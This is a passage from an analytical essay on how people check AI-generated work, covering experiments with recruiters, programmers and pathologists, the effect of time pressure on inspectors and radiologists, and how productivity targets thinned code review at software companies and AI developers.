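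| AI | Recruiter's decisions that were right | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Bad (75%) | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Good (85%) | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The rows with AI show the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI. The 1 to 10 score also reflects how confident the recruiters were.

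Recruiters with the bad AI did better than those with the good one, but the evidence for this is weak. They made the right decision one percentage point more often, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed about half the time (p = 0.52). On the 1 to 10 score, the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which controls the analysis includes.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each résumé than those with no AI. But recruiters with the good AI weren't significantly faster than those with no AI, and all groups clicked on about the same amount of information. The data better fit the idea that a visibly flawed AI makes people slow down than the idea that a good AI makes them less attentive.

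Recruiters with the good AI would have made better decisions on this task if they had intervened less. Copying every recommendation would have made them right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. They followed the AI for about 74% of candidates, and overruling it lowered their accuracy overall. Even recruiters whose AI was always right, and who knew it was nearly always right, made mistakes on 15% of candidates.

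Dell'Acqua attributes most of the bad AI's benefit to experienced recruiters, who were more willing to rely on their own judgment. The bad AI raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. But the estimate for the less experienced group has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true benefit could easily be the same for both groups.

The HBS AI Institute's 2026 retrospective, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls these results "clear and striking". That description fits the results for the time people spent, but not for their accuracy. The experiment also used a scoring algorithm from before the current generation of AI, and each decision took less than a minute, so the task was very different from reviewing a 40-page report from a current model.

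*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. A person has little reason to investigate if the AI will decide anyway, so an employer who wants the person's effort is more likely to give that person the final say and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

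Employers usually have options other than buying a worse AI, though. In the recruiter example with the 87.5% accurate AI, halving the cost of effort from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts wrong decisions from 1.6% to about 0.6%, which is lower than the rate with the 75% accurate AI at the original cost of effort.

### Checks that miss the error

A more recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), recorded how 36 programmers checked an AI coding agent's work as they each completed six short Python tasks with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a bug that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent bug that the supplied tests missed. The instructions warned the programmers that the tests covered only basic functionality.

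Programmers readily noticed the visible failures, since they couldn't move on until the tests passed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent bugs (39%). The rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, and it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer tried to check the code beyond running the compulsory tests, but often in a way that couldn't have revealed the bug. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases the programmer produced evidence of the bug, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't realise anything was wrong.

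The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether their checks had worked. For the silent bugs they failed to fix, 79% of confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers their results, and the share of silent bugs fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The programmers checked about as often as before, but they targeted their checks better. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed.

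The argument that people limit their checking sensibly assumes they know how many errors they catch. Suppose 10% of an AI's drafts contain an error, and a checker looks through one and finds nothing. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the chance that the draft still contains one is about 1%. If the checker catches only 39%, it is about 6%. Someone who believes they catch 90% but actually catches 39% will stop checking too early, even if they perfectly weigh the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors.

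Participants described both choosing to check less and doing so without noticing. One programmer said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people described checking less when they were short of time, when little depended on the result, or when the AI had been doing well. One said that it was a matter of discipline and that they knew what they were doing. Another said that they might not even realise it when they were busy.

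A visible failure may bring attention back, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

The experiment didn't vary the agent's reliability, and the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than one would expect from a current agent on problems this short. People who rarely see a failure might check even less, but programmers who would have to maintain the code might check more.

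### When better AI lets more errors through

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily let more errors reach the user, because more reliable AI makes fewer errors. The share of documents that reach the user with an error is the share that contain an error multiplied by the share of those errors that the check misses.

| Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Documents with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
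| 10% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 70% | 1.5% |

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 30%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls only from 1% to 0.7%. The AI makes a tenth as many errors, but only 30% fewer reach the user. If people stop checking altogether, the rate of uncaught errors returns to 1%.

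More errors escape if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the last row, the error rate halves but the miss rate triples, from 10% to 30%, so escaped errors rise to 1.5%. The user would benefit only if detection stayed above 80%. Modest improvements in AI are therefore riskier than large ones, at least if they are enough to make people relax. Escaped errors are also more likely to rise if people were very good at checking to begin with. If the original detection rate had been 95%, escaped errors would have started at 0.5%, and the fall to 30% detection would have raised them to 0.7% despite the tenfold improvement in the AI.

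In the baggage-screening experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate only quadrupled, so the number of missed targets fell by 92%. But participants had to look at every bag. Checkers at work can also skip or skim documents, so their detection rate could fall further.

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors without checking any less. Better AI may eliminate the obvious mistakes first and leave the subtle ones, which are harder to find with the same effort. A manager who sees this decline shouldn't assume that reviewers have become lazy.

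Total harm can rise even when the share of documents with an escaped error falls. Cheaper drafts lead to more documents, and each escaped error could also do more damage if people start to trust the AI with more important work. In the example with 30% detection, a 43% increase in the average damage per escaped error would cancel the drop in that share from 1% to 0.7%.

Whether it is a mistake to check less depends on how much the checking costs and how much harm the missed errors do. If 1% of documents contain an error, a check that detects 90% of errors will catch six more per 1,000 documents than one that detects 30%. If the more thorough check costs an extra $50 per document, that is $50,000, or about $8,300 for each additional error caught. Spending that much makes sense to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a typo in a product description.

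## What happens when each check gets less time

An employer's daily quota or a deadline for a batch of drafts often determines how long a checker can spend on each item. Even a checker who cares about the result and never becomes complacent will miss more errors when they have less time.

### Minutes and missed errors

Suppose that a checker searches a document at random, with the same chance in every moment of spotting an error not yet found. The detection rate after t minutes is then:

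1 − e^(−αt)

Here α is the rate at which the checker finds errors. If α is 0.2 per minute, an error takes five minutes to find on average. The checker finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and only another 23% in the next five.

The table applies this to a reviewer who has 400 minutes a day for checking, when 5% of items contain an error.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Detection rate | Errors caught a day | Errors escaped a day |
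|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 10 | 86% | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 5 | 63% | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| 160 | 2.5 | 39% | 3.15 | 4.85 |

When a reviewer's load doubles from 40 items a day to 80 but their working time stays the same, they miss more than five times as many errors. Twice as many errors arrive, and the share the reviewer misses rises from 14% to 37%. A manager could easily mistake this for progress, because the reviewer catches 2.5 errors a day instead of 1.7 and the missed errors may not be discovered for months.

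A shorter check can still be the right choice. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) sets inspection speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. Suppose a minute of checking costs $1 and a missed error costs $1,000. If 5% of items contain an error, the best check lasts about 11.5 minutes. Checking time and missed errors then cost about $17 per item, compared with $23 for a five-minute check. If only 1% of items contain an error, the best check lasts 3.5 minutes, so a five-minute check is too long.

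Real searches fit the formula fairly well. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people searched images for targets, and their search times closely followed an exponential curve (R² = 0.946). But the fitted curve only begins to rise after about 53 seconds. Checking a document probably also has a start-up time, since the checker has to work out what the document is for before spotting errors. If that takes two minutes per item, the reviewer with 80 items lets through 2.2 errors a day instead of 1.47.

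Extra time also stops helping after a point. In *The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance under time constraint*, people searching a screen were less accurate under the shortest time limit, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the medium and long limits. An employer whose checkers have plenty of time may be able to cut some of it without losing much accuracy.

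The formula assumes that a checker would find every error given enough time. If the checker can't recognise 30% of them, doubling the load from 40 items to 80 raises escaped errors from 0.8 to 2.2 a day, which is less than a threefold increase.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

The effect of having less time for each check is hard to measure in a real workplace, because a heavier workload often comes with changes in pay, fatigue or the difficulty of the work. The US Patent Office offers a better comparison than most. It gives examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

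An examiner must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. Obviousness is one of the most laborious reasons to establish, because the examiner has to find earlier inventions and explain why it would have been obvious to combine or modify them. An examiner who runs out of time before finishing this work has to approve the application.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. It compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so differences in strictness between examiners don't explain the results. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group, so senior examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

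As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, their grant rates went up by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls and the sample. The average grant rate was 68%. Obviousness made up a smaller share of their rejections, and they contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted. Both shares fell by about 4 percentage points.

Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted and then drifted down while they stayed at the same grade, so becoming more lenient with age or comfort in the job probably doesn't explain the jumps. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that they were learning to work within the shorter time.

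Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher grant rates. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on some or all of their own decisions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight. Obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, which fits a shortage of time better than a general loss of care.

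A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate. Frakes and Wasserman couldn't observe which patents were invalid, so they looked at whether owners later paid to keep their patents in force. Owners were 22 points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner was at GS-14 rather than GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

The eight-year drop in renewals is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply a grant rate of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 are extra. Even if owners renewed none of these, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points. Either the shorter time also weakened patents that examiners would have granted anyway, or the comparison reflects something besides time. The change in grant rates is therefore better evidence than the change in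 renewals.

### Food inspectors who want to go home

The change in time is smaller in food inspections, but easier to separate from other changes. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) covers 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey.

Inspectors who start a visit late have a reason to hurry, because if they stop halfway they have to travel back the next day. Ibanez and Toffel used the length of each business's previous inspection to identify visits that were likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time. They compared these with other visits by the same inspector to the same business.

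*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, reports in its online supplement that inspections at risk of running late were 4.3% shorter and produced 5.0% fewer citations for violations. The number of citations per hour didn't change significantly. The inspectors seem to have found fewer violations because they left sooner, rather than because they worked less effectively.

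Tiredness had a separate effect. Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced citations by 3.7%, and citations per hour also fell.

A 4.3% cut is less than three minutes of an average 63-minute inspection, so a 5% loss of citations is surprisingly large. The exponential formula predicts a loss of only 1.4% from the same percentage cut to the 10-minute check in the example. But the true loss of citations could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%. Inspectors also have to document each violation and sometimes argue about it with the owner, so they may have noticed some problems without citing them.

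Hurried inspectors may have cut the less important checks first, which would be sensible. Their citations for less serious violations fell by 6.3%, while citations for critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, showed no significant change. But the results for critical violations are compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 4% rise, so they don't show that inspectors protected the more important checks.

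*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if they were neither hurried nor tired, and if the extra scrutiny they apply after visiting a business with many violations were doubled. Most of that increase would therefore not come from giving inspectors more time at the end of the day.

### Radiologists at double speed

A much larger cut in time had a much larger effect in a 2015 pilot experiment, which lead researcher Evgeniya Sokolovskaya discusses in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse when hurried.

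The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 27%. This is close to the 2.7-fold increase in the share of missed errors when the reviewer in the example goes from ten minutes to five, but the match is partly luck. There were so few misses that a rough 95% interval for the increase runs from 1.1-fold to more than sixfold, and even that doesn't account for the same five people reading all the scans. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals.

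Muroff and Berlin (2019), in *Speed Versus Interpretation Accuracy*, reviewed the evidence on radiologists and concluded that nobody had established a credible relationship between speed and accuracy. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they complained that many studies used few radiologists and few scans, which is also true of the pilot.

Larger studies of ordinary work don't settle whether hurrying causes errors, because they don't control who hurries or why. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans with and without reporting errors. Radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with errors and 25.0 minutes on the comparison scans. The difference was not significant for CT scans or X-rays. But difficult scans probably take longer and cause more errors, which could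 hide any harm from hurrying.

AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* seems to show the opposite, but it doesn't prove that radiologists made more errors per scan on busier shifts. They read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts when they made an error and 34.1 on shifts when they didn't. A longer list gives a radiologist more chances to make an error even if their accuracy never changes.

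Part of the disagreement comes from confusing differences between fast and slow readers with the effect of making the same reader go faster. A radiologist who naturally reads fast may be very good, so fast readers needn't be less accurate than slow ones. The pilot made the same people work faster than they normally would, which is closer to what happens when an employer doubles a reviewer's workload.

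### AI advice against the clock

Time pressure can also change how much people rely on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most of them experienced pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

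Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017), on a scale where 0 means keeping the earlier unaided estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's.

Some of that increase may not be reliance on the AI. The measure counts any change from a person's earlier estimate as reliance, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next. Time pressure could therefore make a pathologist who ignored the AI appear to rely on it somewhat more.

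Participants abandoned correct judgments just as often with the time limit as without it. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which someone had correctly judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the total, but gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. But that difference could easily be chance, because there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely.

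It may be sensible for people to rely more on AI when they are hurried. Without AI, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 under the time limit. With AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a significant change. Hurried pathologists with AI were slightly more accurate on average than unhurried pathologists without it, although everyone did the AI round second and may have benefited from practice. If time pressure makes a person's own judgment worse and leaves the AI's advice unchanged, the person should give the advice more weight, but they also have less time to notice when it is wrong.

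Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicting students' performance stayed closer to the AI prediction they started from when they had less time. In another 2022 experiment, by Rieger and Manzey, people relied on automation less when time was short. A third 2022 study, by Zong and Guo, found that time pressure had no significant effect on how strongly an initial figure influenced consumers' price judgments, although it didn't test AI advice.

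A fixed countdown also differs from a long queue of work. Someone with ten seconds per image can't move time from easy images to hard ones, but a reviewer with 80 documents can skim most and study a few. The reviewer may use the time better this way, or may skim the wrong documents.

### From inspections to AI drafts

The patent office is probably the closest of these workplaces to an office that checks AI drafts. An application becomes a patent unless the examiner can justify refusing it, and an AI draft often goes out unless the reviewer objects, so running out of time leads to approval in both cases. The most laborious checks are also the easiest to drop, such as building a case that an invention is obvious or opening the sources cited in an AI-written report. Software reviewers face a similar choice about which checks to drop as the number of proposed changes grows.

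The effects are much less likely to be the same size when people check AI output. A food inspector works from a known set of rules and can measure a freezer's temperature, while the errors in an AI-written market analysis are less predictable and often sit in polished prose. The inspectors and examiners also had far longer for each check than many reviewers of AI drafts do, and halving a 20-hour check may do different damage from halving a 10-minute one.

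Errors that are harder to spot have a lower α in the formula. Suppose polished AI errors take 20 minutes to find on average instead of five, so α is 0.05. A reviewer who checks 40 items for 10 minutes each misses 61% of the errors and lets through 1.2 a day. With 80 items at five minutes each, the reviewer misses 78% and lets through 3.1 a day.

Doubling the load now multiplies escaped errors by 2.6 instead of 5.4, but only because the longer check already missed many errors. To catch 86% of these errors, as the 10-minute check did in the original example, the reviewer would need 40 minutes per item and could check only 10 items a day. An employer therefore weakens the check by giving reviewers the same 10 minutes for AI drafts that they once had for drafts with more obvious mistakes, even though the schedule hasn't changed.

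## Productivity targets and code review

Schedules limit how long people can spend checking work. Output targets also make people want to spend less time on it, because checking a colleague's work usually adds nothing to their own count.

Some of the best evidence comes from software companies, which automatically log much of their developers' work. A developer who wants to change shared code submits the change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before merging. Employers can easily count merged pull requests, but careful reviewing is much harder to measure, because a reviewer who reads for an hour and finds no problems can leave the same record as one who approves in ten seconds.

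### Rewarding what is easy to count

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for a worker's time and energy, strongly rewarding the tasks an employer can measure reduces the worker's effort on those it can't. The best reward for a measurable task may therefore be small or even zero.

Suppose a developer spends w hours a week writing code and r hours reviewing other people's code, and chooses both to maximise:

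(24 + b)w + 24r − ½w² − ½r² − ½wr

The developer gets $24 worth of satisfaction from each hour of either task, plus a bonus of b dollars for each hour of writing. The subtracted terms are the cost of effort, which grows with the hours worked. The last term makes an hour of reviewing more tiring for someone who has already spent a long time writing. This is a simplified version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, with invented numbers.

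| Bonus per hour of writing | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| $6 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| $12 | 32 | 8 | 40 |

With the $12 bonus, the developer works eight more hours a week but spends half as long reviewing. An employer that tracked only hours worked and code produced would think the bonus had worked well.

In this example, each extra hour of writing takes half an hour away from reviewing. If an extra hour of either task is worth $20 to the employer, the best bonus is 20 − ½ × 20 = $10, assuming the employer can adjust the base salary to keep the job equally attractive. If an hour of reviewing is worth $40, the best bonus is zero. So a bonus that reduces reviewing can still be worthwhile if the extra code is worth more than the lost reviews.

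In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, the best bonus is smaller still if chance affects the measured output and workers dislike uncertain pay. One solution they discuss is to split the job, so that some people do the work that is easy to measure and others do the rest for a fixed salary.

AI can strengthen the effect of a bonus even when the amount stays the same. A payment of $12 per merged pull request is worth $6 an hour if each request takes two hours to write, and $12 an hour if AI cuts that to one hour. The developer in the example would go from writing 12 pull requests a week to 32, and would spend 8 hours reviewing instead of 12. If every developer did the same, the time available to review each pull request would fall from an hour to 15 minutes.

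If an employer sets a fixed target of 12 pull requests a week and AI halves the time each one takes to write, the developer can meet the target in 12 hours instead of 24 and has more time to review. But if the employer then doubles the target, the developer again spends 24 hours writing and has the same 12 hours as before to review twice as many pull requests.

### A mandate to double output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that set a productivity target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

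The company roughly met the target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more people writing code by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer doubled.

The next table shows how review changed. A *silent approval* is a review that approves a pull request without a written comment. The last two columns apply the percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310.

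| Type of review | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed and commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

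These figures fit the example with the doubled target better than the one with the bonus. If developers had moved effort from reviewing to writing, each reviewer would probably have commented on fewer pull requests, but that number held steady. The company seems to have used the time AI saved to produce more code, without adding much careful review.

Reviewers' workload also grew by more than the number of pull requests, because the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61. Careful review became slower too. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge, and at the peak they took at least 114. This gives a developer with a target to meet good reason to prefer a reviewer who approves quickly.

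Developers don't appear to have met the target by gaming it. The share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that developers weren't splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance, so padding with maintenance doesn't seem to explain the higher counts either. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output that He and colleagues attribute to developers' own use of AI.

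The study isn't a clean test of Holmström and Milgrom's theory, because every developer had the same target and there was no similar company with the same AI tools but no target. Output barely changed on the day of the announcement. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5-fold, but they can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

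Company policy also contributed to the decline in human review. Automated review spread to nearly everyone's pull requests around the time of the mandate, and the company later began approving some changes automatically. In the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, a worker checks less than the employer wants, whereas here the employer chose to drop some human checks.

### Did the code get worse?

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo faulty changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If reviewers had let through many more serious errors, that share should have risen.

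He and colleagues also looked at whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the seven days after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78), so developers seem to have been more active in general rather than specifically repairing AI code.

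AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review, so reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. This is consistent with the company-wide decline in review, because a comparison within one month can't detect a fall that affects all pull requests equally.

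The company may have stopped doing reviews that weren't catching much. The automated reviewers may also have caught the errors that people used to catch, though whether AI reviewers are good enough is a separate question. Either way, these results are evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to broken software.

Reverts are much weaker evidence about slow damage. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Code that works today but is needlessly complicated may never be reverted, even though it will make later changes slower and riskier. The company's data also didn't include outages or a record of reported bugs.

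At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This could be a warning sign if they were fixing new bugs that AI had introduced, but they may have been clearing a backlog of old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which. The label for AI-written changes is also imperfect, since developers may have given AI the safer work.

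### What reviewers say about the pressure

Logs can show that a reviewer left no comment, but not whether the reviewer read the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on reviewers' own accounts, through interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most chosen for their heavy reviewing loads, and 2,590 usable survey responses from others there.

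In the survey, 41% of respondents said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. The next table compares respondents' experience with the period before AI-assisted coding. Those not counted in the table reported no change.

| Experience | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
|---|---|---|
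| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pull requests that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who couldn't explain their changes | 49% | 26% |

Several interviewees traced the pressure to how managers plan and reward work. One complained that "leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and that nobody factors in time for code review. Another said people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". A third mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews.

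These comments closely match the multitask theory, but they come from a few people with unusually heavy reviewing loads. They show that some developers believe their managers leave review out of time estimates, but they don't show how many managers actually do this.

Authors can also pass work on to reviewers. An author who submits AI-written code without reading it saves time and still gets credit for the pull request. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does and why, often without the author's help. One interviewee described coaching an author's AI tool through the author, who passed the review comments on to it. This is an externality within the team, because the author's shortcut makes more work for the reviewer.

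The survey's response rate was only 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished it. People fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the problem, while those with the longest queues may have been too busy, which would understate it. The comparisons with the period before AI also depend on respondents' memories, and most use only about 240 to 320 answers.

But respondents also said that pull request descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and that authors were less likely to leave reviewers' comments unaddressed. They reported no significant change in how often colleagues merged pull requests that respondents had wanted to review. Most of those who had used AI to help them review thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but people who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because those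 with the most to review were the most likely to try it.

Reviewers may also be checking different things instead of checking less. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. If an automated reviewer has already pointed out the small mistakes, a person who reads the code carefully may have nothing to add. So some of the silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues could have followed a careful check. But the reports of less thorough reviews make it unlikely that all of them did.

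### Review at AI developers

The companies and projects that build AI are among its heaviest users, so they may offer an early view of where code review is heading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations working on AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

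The accounts that merged the most pull requests received the least review. Bodkin and colleagues use the term "fleet operators" for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, or about 23 a week. By 2026, fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests received a review from another person.

That figure does not isolate the effect of running many AI agents, because the researchers defined the group by volume, whether or not there was any evidence of AI use. Only about 50% of fleet operators' pull requests received a human review in early 2024, before agents arrived. Among projects that were active throughout, the later rate was about 40%. The fall from 50% to 40% is a better guide to the change over time than the headline figure of under 30%, which partly reflects a different mix of projects.

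For everyone else, the share of pull requests that were reviewed changed much less. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. They detected AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, so many of the others probably involved AI too.

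The depth of review fell much further. Compared with early 2024, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests and 54% fewer on other pull requests. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. The same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as much code would mean 65% fewer comments per line. So the decline could come mostly from reviewers writing about as many comments as before on far more code, as at the company with the doubled target.

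Public projects may be a poor guide to what AI companies do with their private code. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how much of that code people check.

The growth in volume makes that difficult. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If each engineer spends as long reviewing as before, each line gets an eighth of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint inside the company. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code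 anymore".

But broader evidence from public projects points the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 over 50% of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers may have tried merging agents' work unchecked and then decided against it.

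How reassuring this is depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. That developer may check the code properly, but may also share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above the human rate if that developer counts as a reviewer, and below it if the developer counts as the author.

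Public projects also differ from the company that He and colleagues studied in many ways besides having no company-wide target. For example, they rely on unpaid maintainers. The contrast therefore can't show that the target caused the company's decline in review, but it does show that human review can continue when AI writes the code.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage in which customers couldn't check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reporting by the *Financial Times* and CNBC based on internal documents. A document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Both outlets had seen documents with the original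 wording (Fortune, 2026).

The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this rule as fact. But Rogelberg (2026) reported at the time, in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that Amazon denied it.

Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its systems for letting one person's mistake do so much damage, and said the cause was unrelated to AI.

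The two accounts of the outages don't entirely contradict each other. The deleted line was about a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denial covers incidents from about one week. The deletion could have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing admission. The accounts do conflict on the sign-off rule. Managers might have proposed the rule without adopting it, but the published reports don't show whether that happened.

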